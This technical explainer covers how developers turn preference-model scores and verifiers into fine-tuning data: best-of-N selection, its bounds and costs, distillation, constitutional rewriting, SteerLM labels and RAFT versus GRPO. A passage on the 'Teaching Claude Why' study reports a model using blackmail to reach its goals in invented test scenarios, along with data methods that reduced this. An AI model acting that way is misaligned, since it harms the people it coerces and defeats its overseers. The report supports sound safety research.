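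The win rate in the table is how often the preference model scores the best of N answers above one more answer from the model that generated them. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this rate cannot exceed N/(N + 1). The extra answer wins only if it is the best of all N + 1 answers, which happens once in N + 1 times when there are no ties. For N = 64 the limit is 98%, but human judges in the WebGPT project preferred the best-of-64 answer 68% of the time. Part of that gap comes from disagreement between people, and part from the preference model's errors. A larger N gives the preference model more chances to pick an answer that it scores too highly.

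Selection moves the answers away from what the starting checkpoint would normally write, and developers can estimate how far. Imagine ranking every possible answer by score and giving each a position *u*, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of N is more likely to fall near the top, with density N*u*^(N−1), and the KL divergence between the two is

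$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is an upper limit. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Selection can at most double the probability of the good answer, however many candidates the model generates, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats for N = 64. It is accurate when the model almost never writes the same answer twice, as with essays, but gives far too high a value for one-word answers.

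At each N in the table, the expected gain is about 1.3 times the square root of the largest possible divergence. Anthropic saw a similar square-root pattern in reinforcement learning. The divergence in the table is for the selected answers, which the fine-tuned model may copy imperfectly, so developers still need to measure the fine-tuned model directly.

### What generation and scoring cost

In the table's example, with 16 candidates, the model generates 400 million tokens, of which 25 million go into the training data. Raising N to 64 would add 1.2 billion generated tokens but no training examples.

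A small model can still do this quickly. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a model with 7 billion parameters to generate about 35,000 answers to mathematics problems per hour on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. At that rate, the 800,000 candidates in the example would take about 23 hours. Larger models and long reasoning answers take longer. If each answer had 10,000 tokens instead of 500, the same round would need 8 billion tokens.

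Scoring the candidates with a scalar preference model adds little compute, especially if developers follow Lambert's suggestion to sort them by length first, which avoids wasting compute on padding short answers to match long ones. A generative judge can need much more compute. *C2* (2026) compared a judge that reasons before its verdict with one that also writes a rubric first. Each judge picked the best of 8 candidates, and its picks were used to fine-tune a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model. The model trained on the rubric judge's picks won 42.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark for chat assistants, compared with 39.9% for the model trained on the other judge's picks.

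The rubric judge took 4.8 seconds per benchmark example on one A100, and the other judge took 2.0 seconds. A knockout tournament for each of the 50,000 prompts would need 750,000 judgments. Making them one at a time would take about 1,000 hours with the rubric judge and about 410 with the other. Running many at once would take less time, but developers should still account for scoring time before they choose N.

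### Selection rules on one table of scores

The original statistical version of rejection sampling doesn't choose a winner. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) gives its rule, which accepts each candidate separately with probability

$$P(\text{accept}) = e^{(r - r_{\max})/\alpha}$$

where *r* is the candidate's score, *r*max is an upper limit on the score, and a smaller α means a stronger preference for high scores. With α = 0.2, a candidate that scores 1 point below the limit has a 0.7% chance of acceptance. Most candidates would go to waste, so in practice developers keep a fixed share of them instead.

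They can choose that share in several ways, which give quite different datasets. Lambert compares two of them on these scores for five prompts with four candidates each:

| Prompt | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

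The next table adds three more rules and shows how many answers each one keeps.

| Rule | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best per prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Best five overall | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Every score of 0.5 or more | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Scores of 0.5 or more, at most two per prompt | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
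| Best per prompt, if it scores 0.7 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The "best five overall" rule drops prompt 5 and keeps two answers to prompt 3. If the answers to prompt 5 score low because the prompt is hard, the model is not trained on it. Over thousands of prompts, this rule can remove most of the difficult ones while raising the dataset's average score.

Selecting the best answers overall also compares scores between prompts, although Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only within one prompt. Adding 1 to every score for prompt 5 would not change how its answers rank, but the best five overall would become all four of its answers and one answer to prompt 3. A score threshold has the same weakness. Selecting the best answer per prompt is the safest default because it uses only comparisons that the preference model was trained to make, but it keeps an answer even when all the candidates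 are bad.

A threshold works better when the score has a natural zero. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), a language model wrote several explanations of what a customer might want next. The score measured how much each explanation helped a second model predict the right item, compared with predicting it from the customer's history alone. The researchers kept the best explanation only if its score was positive. Developers with an ordinary preference model can get a similar zero by scoring a reference answer to each prompt, such as the one already in their SFT data, and keeping the best candidate only if it scores higher.

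Verifiers give every correct answer the same mark, so many answers tie. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on weather reporting, kept at most two correct runs per question, preferring those with fewer code execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter length. Training on runs selected this way also teaches the model a style, in this case short and direct work. Picking at random among the correct answers would avoid this, but would keep more clumsy ones.

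### Keeping hard prompts in the data

Hard prompts can drop out of a dataset even when developers never compare scores between prompts. The makers of MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics answers, generated the same number of candidates for every problem and kept only the correct ones. Tong and colleagues found that, as a result, 51.1% of the hardest problems had no new correct answer, and the hardest level supplied only 10.5% of the answers.

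To solve this, they kept generating until each problem had enough correct answers. One version of their dataset aimed for 40 per problem, and another aimed for more on harder problems, up to 192 for the hardest. They compared both with ordinary sampling, using about 590,000 examples each time. Over six mathematics tests, the version weighted towards hard problems raised the average score of Mistral-7B from 34.3% to 38.8%, and that of Llama 3 8B from 35.2% to 39.7%. Two models already better at mathematics gained only about 1 point. Scores on GSM8K, the easiest of the tests, fell by about 1 point.

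Adding a single correct answer for each missing hard problem did not help much, so hard problems seem to need many answers each. One answer was often enough for easy problems. The main drawback is the computing time, as Tong and colleagues generated about 150 million answers, which took 160 days on one A100. They thought that reaching the target for 85% or 90% of the problems, instead of more than 95%, might give similar results with much less computing.

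Sampling in stages can also reduce the computing needed, because most attempts go to the problems that need them. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that makes 2 attempts at every problem, 10 more at those with no correct answer, and 100 more at those that still have none. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 10% after 2 attempts and more than 99% after all 112. But a very low success rate can mean that the reference answer is wrong, so developers should check some of these problems by hand.

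Easy prompts can also dominate the training data if developers keep every correct answer. Suppose they generate 16 candidates per prompt, and the model gets all 16 right on an easy prompt and 2 right on a hard one. The easy prompt has eight times as many training examples. Keeping at most five correct answers per prompt reduces that to two and a half times as many.

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) measured the effect of limiting how many correct answers are kept for each prompt. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge code by choosing the one correct program from a list of two to five. The model wrote 16 judgments for each list, a verifier marked them, and the researchers trained the model on the correct ones. It chose the right program 51.2% of the time when they used all the correct judgments, and 67.2% of the time when they used at most five per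 list. Guessing would give about 32%. They attribute the difference to overfitting to easy examples, which are especially common for large models because large models get so many answers right.

The 16-point gap is far larger than the margin of error of about 0.5 points, although that margin does not cover variation between repeated training runs. The experiment also generated new judgments after every training step, so the effect may be smaller in a single round with a fixed set of candidates.

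The exact limit may not carry over to a preference model either. A verifier marks all five kept answers as correct, but a preference model ranks the fifth below the first. If scores are normally distributed, the top five of 16 candidates average 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for the best one. Keeping five therefore loses most of the benefit of generating 16 candidates instead of 4. One or two per prompt is a better starting point.

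Strict quality filters can also remove hard prompts. While building Llama 3 in 2024, Meta kept only coding answers that earlier Llama 3 models had marked as correct and well written. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. Developers can catch this by comparing the share of each topic and difficulty level before and after selection.

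### Removing duplicates and reading a sample

Even with one answer per prompt, a dataset can contain many near-copies, because different prompts are often requests for the same thing. For Llama 3, Meta grouped similar conversations and ranked each group by quality multiplied by difficulty. Meta then went down each list, keeping only conversations that differed enough from those already kept, so the highest-ranked of each set of near-copies stayed. A search for identical text would miss most near-copies, since language models often give the same answer in slightly different words.

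The last step before training is to read some of the selected answers. If 2% of them have a certain fault, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one answer with that fault. Reading rejected answers to the same prompts also helps. If 20% of all candidates begin with a compliment but 45% of the selected ones do, the preference model is rewarding compliments. Developers can make the same comparison automatically for length, lists, apologies and refusals. In early rounds of training Llama 3, Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its data. It removed or edited some of the examples and limited the share that contained phrases such as "I'm sorry".

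### What developers have disclosed

For Llama 2, Meta generated candidates only with the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the selected answers. Each round used the newest model and the best preference model available at the time. At first, Meta trained only on answers from the latest round, which made the model lose some skills, such as rhyming. For Llama 3, Meta usually generated 10 to 30 candidates per prompt and kept the one with the highest preference score. The candidates came from the best model of the previous round or from the model that was best at a particular skill.

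In later rounds, Meta also gave Llama 3 system prompts, which are instructions about tone, style or format. For code, these included instructions such as writing useful comments and clear variable names. System prompts improve all the candidates, whereas selection can only choose among them. Meta also used software that let all the candidates for a prompt share the memory used to store it. Together with better memory management, this more than doubled the speed of generation.

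Recent reports describe selecting answers with verifiers more often than with preference models. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained separate expert models for areas such as code and mathematics, then selected from their answers. People checked the answers for creative writing and simple questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company generated several answers per prompt with a model partway through its training and kept only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the company added about 200,000 others, partly from older data.

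Most 2026 reports that say how many candidates were generated give a smaller number than Llama 3's. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for robots and other physical tasks. Its developers generated four candidates per question, used a language model to reject those with poor reasoning, and favoured questions on which the remaining answers agreed. Agreement is a useful sign when there is no answer key, but a model can make the same mistake every time. For each model, *ActICL* (2026) kept 4,000 of its own successful examples, with at most two per question.

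The share of usable answers depends heavily on the model. In *Zephyrus-R1*, 31.7% of runs from a 4-billion-parameter model were fully correct and used the required tool, compared with 55.0% for a 27-billion-parameter model. The smaller model would therefore need about 1.7 times as many attempts to produce the same number of usable answers.

Fine-tuning on correct answers does not guarantee a better model. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* generated 8 answers to each of 6,000 prompts, kept the first answer to each prompt that passed a verifier, and fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the results. None of the checkpoints saved during training beat the starting checkpoint on the development test.

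## Other ways to turn preferences into training text

Selection can only keep answers that the language model has already written. If none of the candidates is good enough, developers can have a stronger model write the answers (distillation) or have a model rewrite its own answers to follow written principles. They can also keep every answer and label each one with its score.

### Answers written by a stronger teacher

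For distillation, developers have a teacher that has already had preference training answer each prompt, and fine-tune a student on its answers. No preference model has to score them. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, explains what the student learns. Averaged over many teacher answers, the SFT loss is

$$H(q, p) = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where *q* is the teacher's distribution of answers and *p* is the student's. The term H(*q*) measures how varied the teacher's own answers are, and training the student cannot change it. Training can only reduce the KL divergence, by making the student's answers more like the teacher's. If the teacher tells people to boil a soft egg for six minutes 95% of the time and for twelve minutes 5% of the time, the student reaches its lowest loss by making the same mistake equally often.

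The teacher writes one answer per prompt, but that answer can be long. Lambert puts the Stanford Alpaca dataset (2023) at about 200 tokens per prompt and the OpenThoughts 3 reasoning dataset (2025) at about 8,000. Companies with closed models have stopped returning the full reasoning, so developers who want it now use open models as teachers more often.

A strong model can also judge answers instead of writing them. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested which of these uses trains a better model. At the time, many developers fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained further on the judgments of the stronger GPT-4. The researchers reproduced this by using 10% of their prompts for SFT and the other 90% for preference training with DPO. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base models on GPT-4's answers to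 all the prompts, with no preference training.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. For most base models, preference training raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. But plain SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or outperformed preference training for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the SFT answers and the judgments, preference training added little or nothing. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude gave the same pattern. The same model judged the training pairs and the final test, which should have favoured preference training, so its failure to outperform SFT on the stronger model's answers is more convincing.

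Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulation of 100 possible answers ranked by quality. The teacher's answers mostly rank around 80th from the bottom and the student's around 40th. Preference training on the student's own answers improves them, but imitating the teacher gives a higher average quality, because the student almost never writes an answer good enough to reward. The simulation assumes a large gap between the two models, and a student that sometimes matched the teacher could gain more from preference training. The researchers also warn against applying their result to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but a language model may need more computation to read and compare two long answers than to write one.

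### Specialist models that write data for a general one

Later work adds evidence that good teachers matter but also shows that training after distillation can still help. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each domain, including mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and web search. All the specialists started from the same base checkpoint and went through large-scale reinforcement learning. They then generated the training data for the final model, with different models producing answers with and without long reasoning.

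The student performed only slightly worse than the specialists in their own domains, and a further round of reinforcement learning closed the gap. That round used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, and a generative judge with a rubric for each general prompt. Sharma and colleagues tested only further training on a strong model's judgments, so their result does not rule out gains from verifiers or better rubrics.

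Specialists also pass on habits that developers may not want. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes an earlier test in which training on answers from expert models improved coding and mathematics scores but made the answers much longer. DeepSeek adjusted its settings to balance accuracy against length. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) raises a similar concern about specialists trained only on questions and final answers. Many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so the way developers train the specialist affects which reasoning the final model learns.

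*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has since changed how it combines its specialists, replacing the final round of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers. The student writes the answer and learns to match the teachers' probabilities for every possible next token. It therefore practises on text that contains its own mistakes, which it would not do in SFT on a teacher's text. DeepSeek also stopped using scalar preference models and instead had the model being trained judge answers against rubrics.

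Lambert points out that on-policy distillation normally requires the student and teacher to divide text into the same tokens. It therefore works best between models from the same company. Developers who want to learn from another company's model usually have only the text it produces, so SFT is still the simpler choice.

### Rewriting answers under written principles

In the supervised stage of *Constitutional AI*, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers. Anthropic started with a model trained to be helpful but not harmless and took these steps:

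1. Give the model a prompt that crowdworkers or another model wrote to provoke harmful behaviour, and have it answer.
2. Pick one of 16 written principles at random and ask the model how its answer breaks that principle.
3. Ask the model to rewrite the answer to remove the problem.
4. Repeat the criticism and rewriting with newly picked principles, four times in all.
5. Pair the original prompt with each rewritten answer, leave out the criticism, and fine-tune a pretrained model on the pairs.

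In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for doing so. The criticism is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The rewritten answer, which advises against it for the same reasons, becomes the training target.

Anthropic used 182,831 such prompts to produce about 731,000 rewritten answers. It added about 271,000 ordinary answers to helpfulness prompts to keep the new model useful. Crowdworkers found the new model less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained with reinforcement learning to be both helpful and harmless. It was also less helpful than both. Anthropic treated this stage as preparation for reinforcement learning, which improved the model further.

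The first rewrite removed most of the harmful content. Later rewrites kept raising the harmlessness score from a separate preference model but lowered the helpfulness score. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated. Writing one first helped smaller models but made almost no difference to large models' scores. Developers with a capable model can therefore try rewriting directly, without generating criticisms.

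A model has to be able to identify what is wrong with its own answer. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) reports that small models could recognise harm in a safety benchmark but differed widely in how well they criticised their own answers, with Llama-based models doing best. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the whole method with Llama 3-8B and reduced the success rate of harmful prompts by 40.8%, but the model became less helpful. After the final preference training, it also showed clear signs of collapse, which Zhang attributes to the poor quality of the model's own output.

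The best recent evidence for rewriting comes from Anthropic's work on agents in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, and it did so in 22% of cases. They then made about 10,000 training examples of similar situations and used a language-model judge to keep only those where the assistant behaved well. SFT on these reduced the rate only to 15%. Filtering by Anthropic's preference-model scores worked even less well, probably because the preference model was poor at judging behaviour in such situations.

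The researchers then added instructions about ethics and openness while generating the answers, and removed the instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both datasets, but in the new one it also explained its values, which the filter could not have added.

In another dataset, the assistant advised users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. Claude then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, a document that describes the values Anthropic wants it to have. Training on 3 million tokens of this data lowered the rate to about 1%, the same as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. Without the rewrite, the rate was 19%. The training examples were quite unlike the test, so the model had probably learned something more general than how to pass it. Still, these are one company's tests of a single kind of failure, and a preference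 model that understood the situations better might have selected better data.

Anthropic said in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution to write conversations, produce answers that fit its values, and rank possible answers, all of which can train later models. Published methods also use constitutions to shape tone and personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote a constitution of about ten statements for each of 11 personalities, including a humorous one and a deliberately harmful one. They had a teacher model follow each constitution while answering prompts, then used DPO to train a smaller student model to prefer those answers to its own.

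The student then wrote 10,000 descriptions of its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on these with SFT. The correlation between three models' preferences for about 150 character traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so the constitution had made their preferences much more alike. The teacher also identified the traits in this test, so an unrelated judge would have been safer. Training on text from a related model can also pass on traits that the text does not visibly express.

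### Training on every answer with its score attached

SteerLM, a method from 2023, keeps bad answers in the dataset and labels each answer by quality. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes the procedure. People rate answers on several attributes, and developers train a scoring model to predict those ratings. The scoring model then labels a larger dataset, scoring each attribute from 0 to 4, and developers fine-tune a language model to write each answer given its prompt and labels. After training, they specify the labels they want, such as high helpfulness and low humour. In *HelpSteer*, a model with 13 billion parameters labelled the data for one with 70 billion.

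For example, suppose "About six minutes" has the label "quality 3" and a friendly answer that says twelve minutes has "quality 1". The model trains on both. If training works, a request for quality 3 makes the correct time more likely, and a request for quality 1 makes the wrong one more likely. Bayes' rule gives the distribution that the model should learn for a label *s*:

$$P(y \mid x, s) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\, P(s \mid x, y)}{P(s \mid x)}$$

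Suppose 30% of all answers open with a compliment, 20% get the top label, and 40% of the answers that open with a compliment get the top label. A model asked for the top label will then open with a compliment 60% of the time (0.3 × 0.4 / 0.2). A model fine-tuned only on the top-labelled answers would do the same if it learned them perfectly. Conditioning therefore reproduces the scorer's preference for compliments just as selection does.

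Low-scoring answers help because real training is imperfect and good examples may be scarce. A mediocre answer can still teach vocabulary, facts and format. Seeing both good and bad answers also teaches the model what the quality label means, since a model that saw only "quality 4" could learn to ignore the label. However, the model may separate the levels poorly and repeat faults from the bad answers when asked for good ones.

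Later studies found problems of this kind. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in the original SteerLM method forces an answer to match the requested labels. SteerLM 2.0 addresses this by generating several answers for the requested labels and training the model towards the distribution that Bayes' rule gives. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM moved very far from the original SFT model, which gave the SteerLM model's answers very low probability. The change could include both improvements and damage, but it is a reason to test the model broadly.

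Researchers still use the method as a baseline. *Steerable by Design* (2026) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 361,018 conversations with SteerLM-style labels. The method makes most sense when developers already have many rated answers of mixed quality, or want to adjust several attributes after training. If they want only the best answers and can easily generate more, selection is simpler.

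### Comparing the methods with selection

The table assumes 50,000 prompts, with 500 tokens for each answer or criticism.

| Method | Text to generate | How good the answers can be | Main source of copied errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, best of 16 | 400 million tokens from the model itself | As good as the best candidate | The generator, where the preference model misses its mistakes |
| Distillation | 25 million tokens from the teacher | About as good as the teacher's | The teacher, including flaws from its own preference training |
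| Revision, one round | 75 million tokens, including the first answer and a criticism | Better than the first answer, if the model can recognise and fix its faults | The model that rewrites, and gaps in the principles |
| Conditioning | None, if rated answers already exist | Usually about as good as the best-labelled answers | The scorer, and whoever wrote the answers |

Distillation can be cheaper than selection even if each teacher token costs ten times as much as a student token. At that price, 25 million teacher tokens cost as much as 250 million student tokens, and selection requires 400 million. Conditioning saves on generation but requires more training. Keeping all 16 candidates for every prompt would mean training on 400 million tokens instead of 25 million.

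The gap between teacher and student affects the choice even more. If scores follow a bell curve and the teacher's average answer is 2 standard deviations above the student's, the student needs about 27 candidates for its best one to score as high on average. With a gap of 3 standard deviations, it needs about 450. Distillation is then clearly better if the student can learn from text so unlike its own, though training on such text sometimes does harm. If a developer's model is already among the strongest, there may be no better teacher, and selection and revision become more useful.

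The methods also differ in how easily developers can correct a known fault. If a preference model overrates compliments, developers who use selection have to retrain the preference model or filter the data. A teacher trained against the same model will probably also write too many compliments. With revision, developers can add a principle against flattery and rewrite the answers to follow it. With conditioning, they can label flattery separately and ask for a low level of it, as long as the scorer can recognise flattery and the data contain enough good answers without it.

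## Fine-tuning on the selected answers, and how it compares with reinforcement learning

Developers fine-tune a model on the selected answers with the ordinary SFT loss. If this works well, a single answer from the new model is almost as good as the best of N answers from the old one. Reinforcement learning can use the same scores and also learns from the rejected answers. It usually performs better, by between a fraction of a point and about 11 points, depending largely on how often the developers generate new candidates. Most of the comparisons use verifiers, so they are only a rough guide to results with preference models.

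### The RAFT procedure

Dong and colleagues began with a simple aim, which was to find the model whose answers have the highest average preference score. Taken literally, the solution is a model that always gives the single highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Nobody can search through every possible answer, so RAFT approaches that solution in steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and have the current model write K answers to each.
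2. Score the answers and keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current model on the kept answers, then return to step 1 with new prompts.

The loop ends when the average score stops rising. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, write the third step as maximising

$$\sum_{(x,a) \in D} \log p(a \mid x)$$

where *D* is the set of prompts and kept answers. This is the SFT loss with its sign reversed. The scores do not appear in it, so an answer that won by 3 points counts exactly as much as one that won by 0.1.

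Dong and colleagues tried the method on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, with prompts from Anthropic's comparison data. With 32 candidates per prompt, the average preference score rose from 0.77 to 2.29. The answers that crowdworkers had chosen in the original data averaged 1.87.

RAFT also needs less memory than reinforcement learning with PPO, because generating, scoring and training are separate jobs that need only one model each. PPO normally keeps four models in memory: the model in training, an unchanged copy for measuring KL divergence, the preference model, and a "critic" that predicts the final score of an unfinished answer.

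### How one answer replaces N

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) worked out in *BOND* what a model learns from such data. Best-of-16 selection makes an answer that beats 90% of the alternatives about 3.3 times as likely as before, and a median answer about 2,000 times less likely. The distillation formula applies here too, with the old model plus best-of-N selection as the teacher. SFT therefore reduces the KL divergence from that teacher to the new model. The divergence reaches zero when the new model's answers, sampled without selection, follow the best-of-N distribution.

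The saving in computation is large for any product with many users. In the earlier example of 50,000 prompts with 16 candidates each, the developers generate 800,000 answers once. Running best-of-16 in the product would generate 15 extra answers per question, so the extra answers would also reach 800,000 after about 53,000 questions.

In practice, a model fine-tuned to imitate best-of-N falls somewhat short of it. Sessa and colleagues trained a summarising model to imitate best-of-8 selection in several ways, and the SFT-only version wrote lower-scoring summaries than the others. SFT penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to an answer that best-of-N would pick, but much less for leaving some probability on mediocre answers. The better versions added a second term that measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, and training on that term requires reinforcement learning.

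*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that even a model that perfectly imitated the selected answers would only match best-of-N sampling from the starting model. Another round of sampling and fine-tuning can improve on this because it selects from better candidates. If the imitation were perfect, two rounds with 4 candidates each would match one round with 16, with only 8 candidates per prompt in total.

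Some products keep best-of-N anyway. Lambert mentions the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat services, which use extra computation on each query. A model for such a product needs only one good answer among its N attempts, so it benefits from trying different approaches. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on math problems. SFT on the best of 16 answers improved the model's best-of-N accuracy, but reinforcement learning designed for best-of-N improved it more.

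### Choosing the starting checkpoint

Fine-tuning usually starts from the checkpoint that generated the candidates. The selected answers are already fairly likely under that model, so fine-tuning can raise their probability without changing much else.

The alternative is to go back to an earlier checkpoint. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* used a model from a first stage of reinforcement learning to write about 1 million reasoning examples, fine-tuned the clean pretraining checkpoint on them, and then started a second stage of reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model. Going back removes any side effects of the first stage that do not show in the selected text, but the new data then has to teach everything the earlier checkpoint lacks. A million examples may be enough for that, but 10,000 chat answers almost certainly are not, so a small round should start from the model that wrote the candidates.

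The starting model also has to produce some good answers. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained models to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. Qwen3-8B was right only 1.2% of the time, which left almost nothing to select. They first fine-tuned it on explanations written by a stronger model, Kimi K3, which raised its accuracy to 31.0%. They then began selecting from its own answers.

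Developers can also train small models on a larger model's selected answers, as Meta did for Llama 2. Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model that started with an average preference score of −1.23. Training on its own selected answers raised the score to 0.21, and training on LLaMA-7B's raised it to 0.74. The second version also used a wider range of words.

### When answers from another writer do harm

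A stronger writer's answers do not always help. In *PhysProver*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to prove statements from physics using a 7-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They gave each model 16 attempts at each of 250 test statements, and the original model proved 34.0% of them.

The researchers then fine-tuned one copy on correct proofs from other sources, a little over half of them written by people and the rest by three proving models. This copy proved 27.6%, a loss of 16 statements. Another copy, trained on correct proofs that the model had written itself, proved 35.6%, a gain of 4 statements. Reinforcement learning gained 6 statements, but its 2-statement lead over training on the model's own proofs could easily be chance.

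Other experiments from 2026 suggest a cause. Researchers fine-tuned several open models on other models' answers to ordinary chat prompts. Scores on instruction following and multiple-choice knowledge mostly held up, but some of the models became much worse at math problems that require long reasoning. Qwen models got worse even when the answers came from much stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so weak teacher models cannot fully explain the decline.

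The researchers tentatively think the training pushes a model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning that it uses badly. The best evidence is that a short round of SFT on chat answers the model had written before the damage restored most of its ability, even though those answers were unrelated to the mathematics tests. However, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not fully recover after training that changed all its weights. Reinforcement learning restored the lost ability in some cases but not in others.

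Training on an unfamiliar style can also help. In the chemistry experiments, the larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, often ran out of space before answering. Training it on Kimi K3's short explanations raised its accuracy from 26.3% to 79.0%, partly because it finished its answers. The risk of training on an unfamiliar style seems greatest for a model that already reasons well in its own.

This affects how much human-written text to mix with the selected answers. Human text can supply facts and styles that the model would never produce, and it slows the loss of variety. But it may worsen a model with extensive specialist training, such as the proof writer. None of these experiments varied only the share of human text, so developers have to find the right share by trial. They could fine-tune copies of the model on data with 0%, 10% and 30% human text, and test each copy on long reasoning as well as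 chat, because any damage may not show in chat answers.

### Number of passes and learning rate

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model's weights, and a pass (or epoch) is one run through all the training examples. If the learning rate or the number of passes is too high, the model can memorise the selected answers and lose other skills. If both are too low, the model barely changes.

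In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) chose settings for each of three datasets by trying 2, 4 and 8 passes through the data at three learning rates and keeping the combination with the best accuracy on separate validation problems. The table compares one of his choices with settings from the other experiments. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

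| Experiment | Model | Passes | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 2 per round | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Aneesh and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Aneesh and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B, with LoRA | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7-billion-parameter proof writer | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chaudhry, mixed problems | Qwen3-4B-Base, with LoRA | 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The proof writer had by far the lowest learning rate, which makes sense because larger updates could damage a model's specialized ability. Chaudhry's four passes were over answers to only 100 problems. When training all the weights on thousands of prompts, one or two passes at a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ is a reasonable start. After that, new candidates will probably help more than another pass over the old ones.

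Chaudhry's log also says that his first version made the easy mistake of leaving the end-of-answer token out of the loss. The models didn't learn when to stop, and 36% of validation answers reached the length limit. He had to restart all the runs with that token included.

### What the rejected answers could teach

SFT on selected answers trains a model to produce similar answers more often, but it doesn't show the model what to avoid. Patel points out that if a model repeats one kind of error in many rejected answers, the training does not directly penalise that error.

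Reinforcement learning can use every answer. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to a prompt, and each answer gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

where *r* is its score. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. The table applies both methods to the earlier question about boiling an egg.

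| Candidate | Score | Weight in RAFT | Weight in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Compliment, six minutes, cold water | 1.4 | 1 | 1.34 |
| B. "About six minutes." | 0.4 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C. Twelve minutes, friendly tone | −0.6 | 0 | −0.45 |
| D. History of egg cookery, no time | −1.6 | 0 | −1.34 |

RAFT indirectly lowers the probability of the other answers, because the probabilities must add up to 1. But nothing in its objective makes it lower the probability of the wrong answer C more than that of the correct answer B. GRPO raises the probability of B and lowers that of C. Neither method removes the needless compliment from A, since both rely on the same scores.

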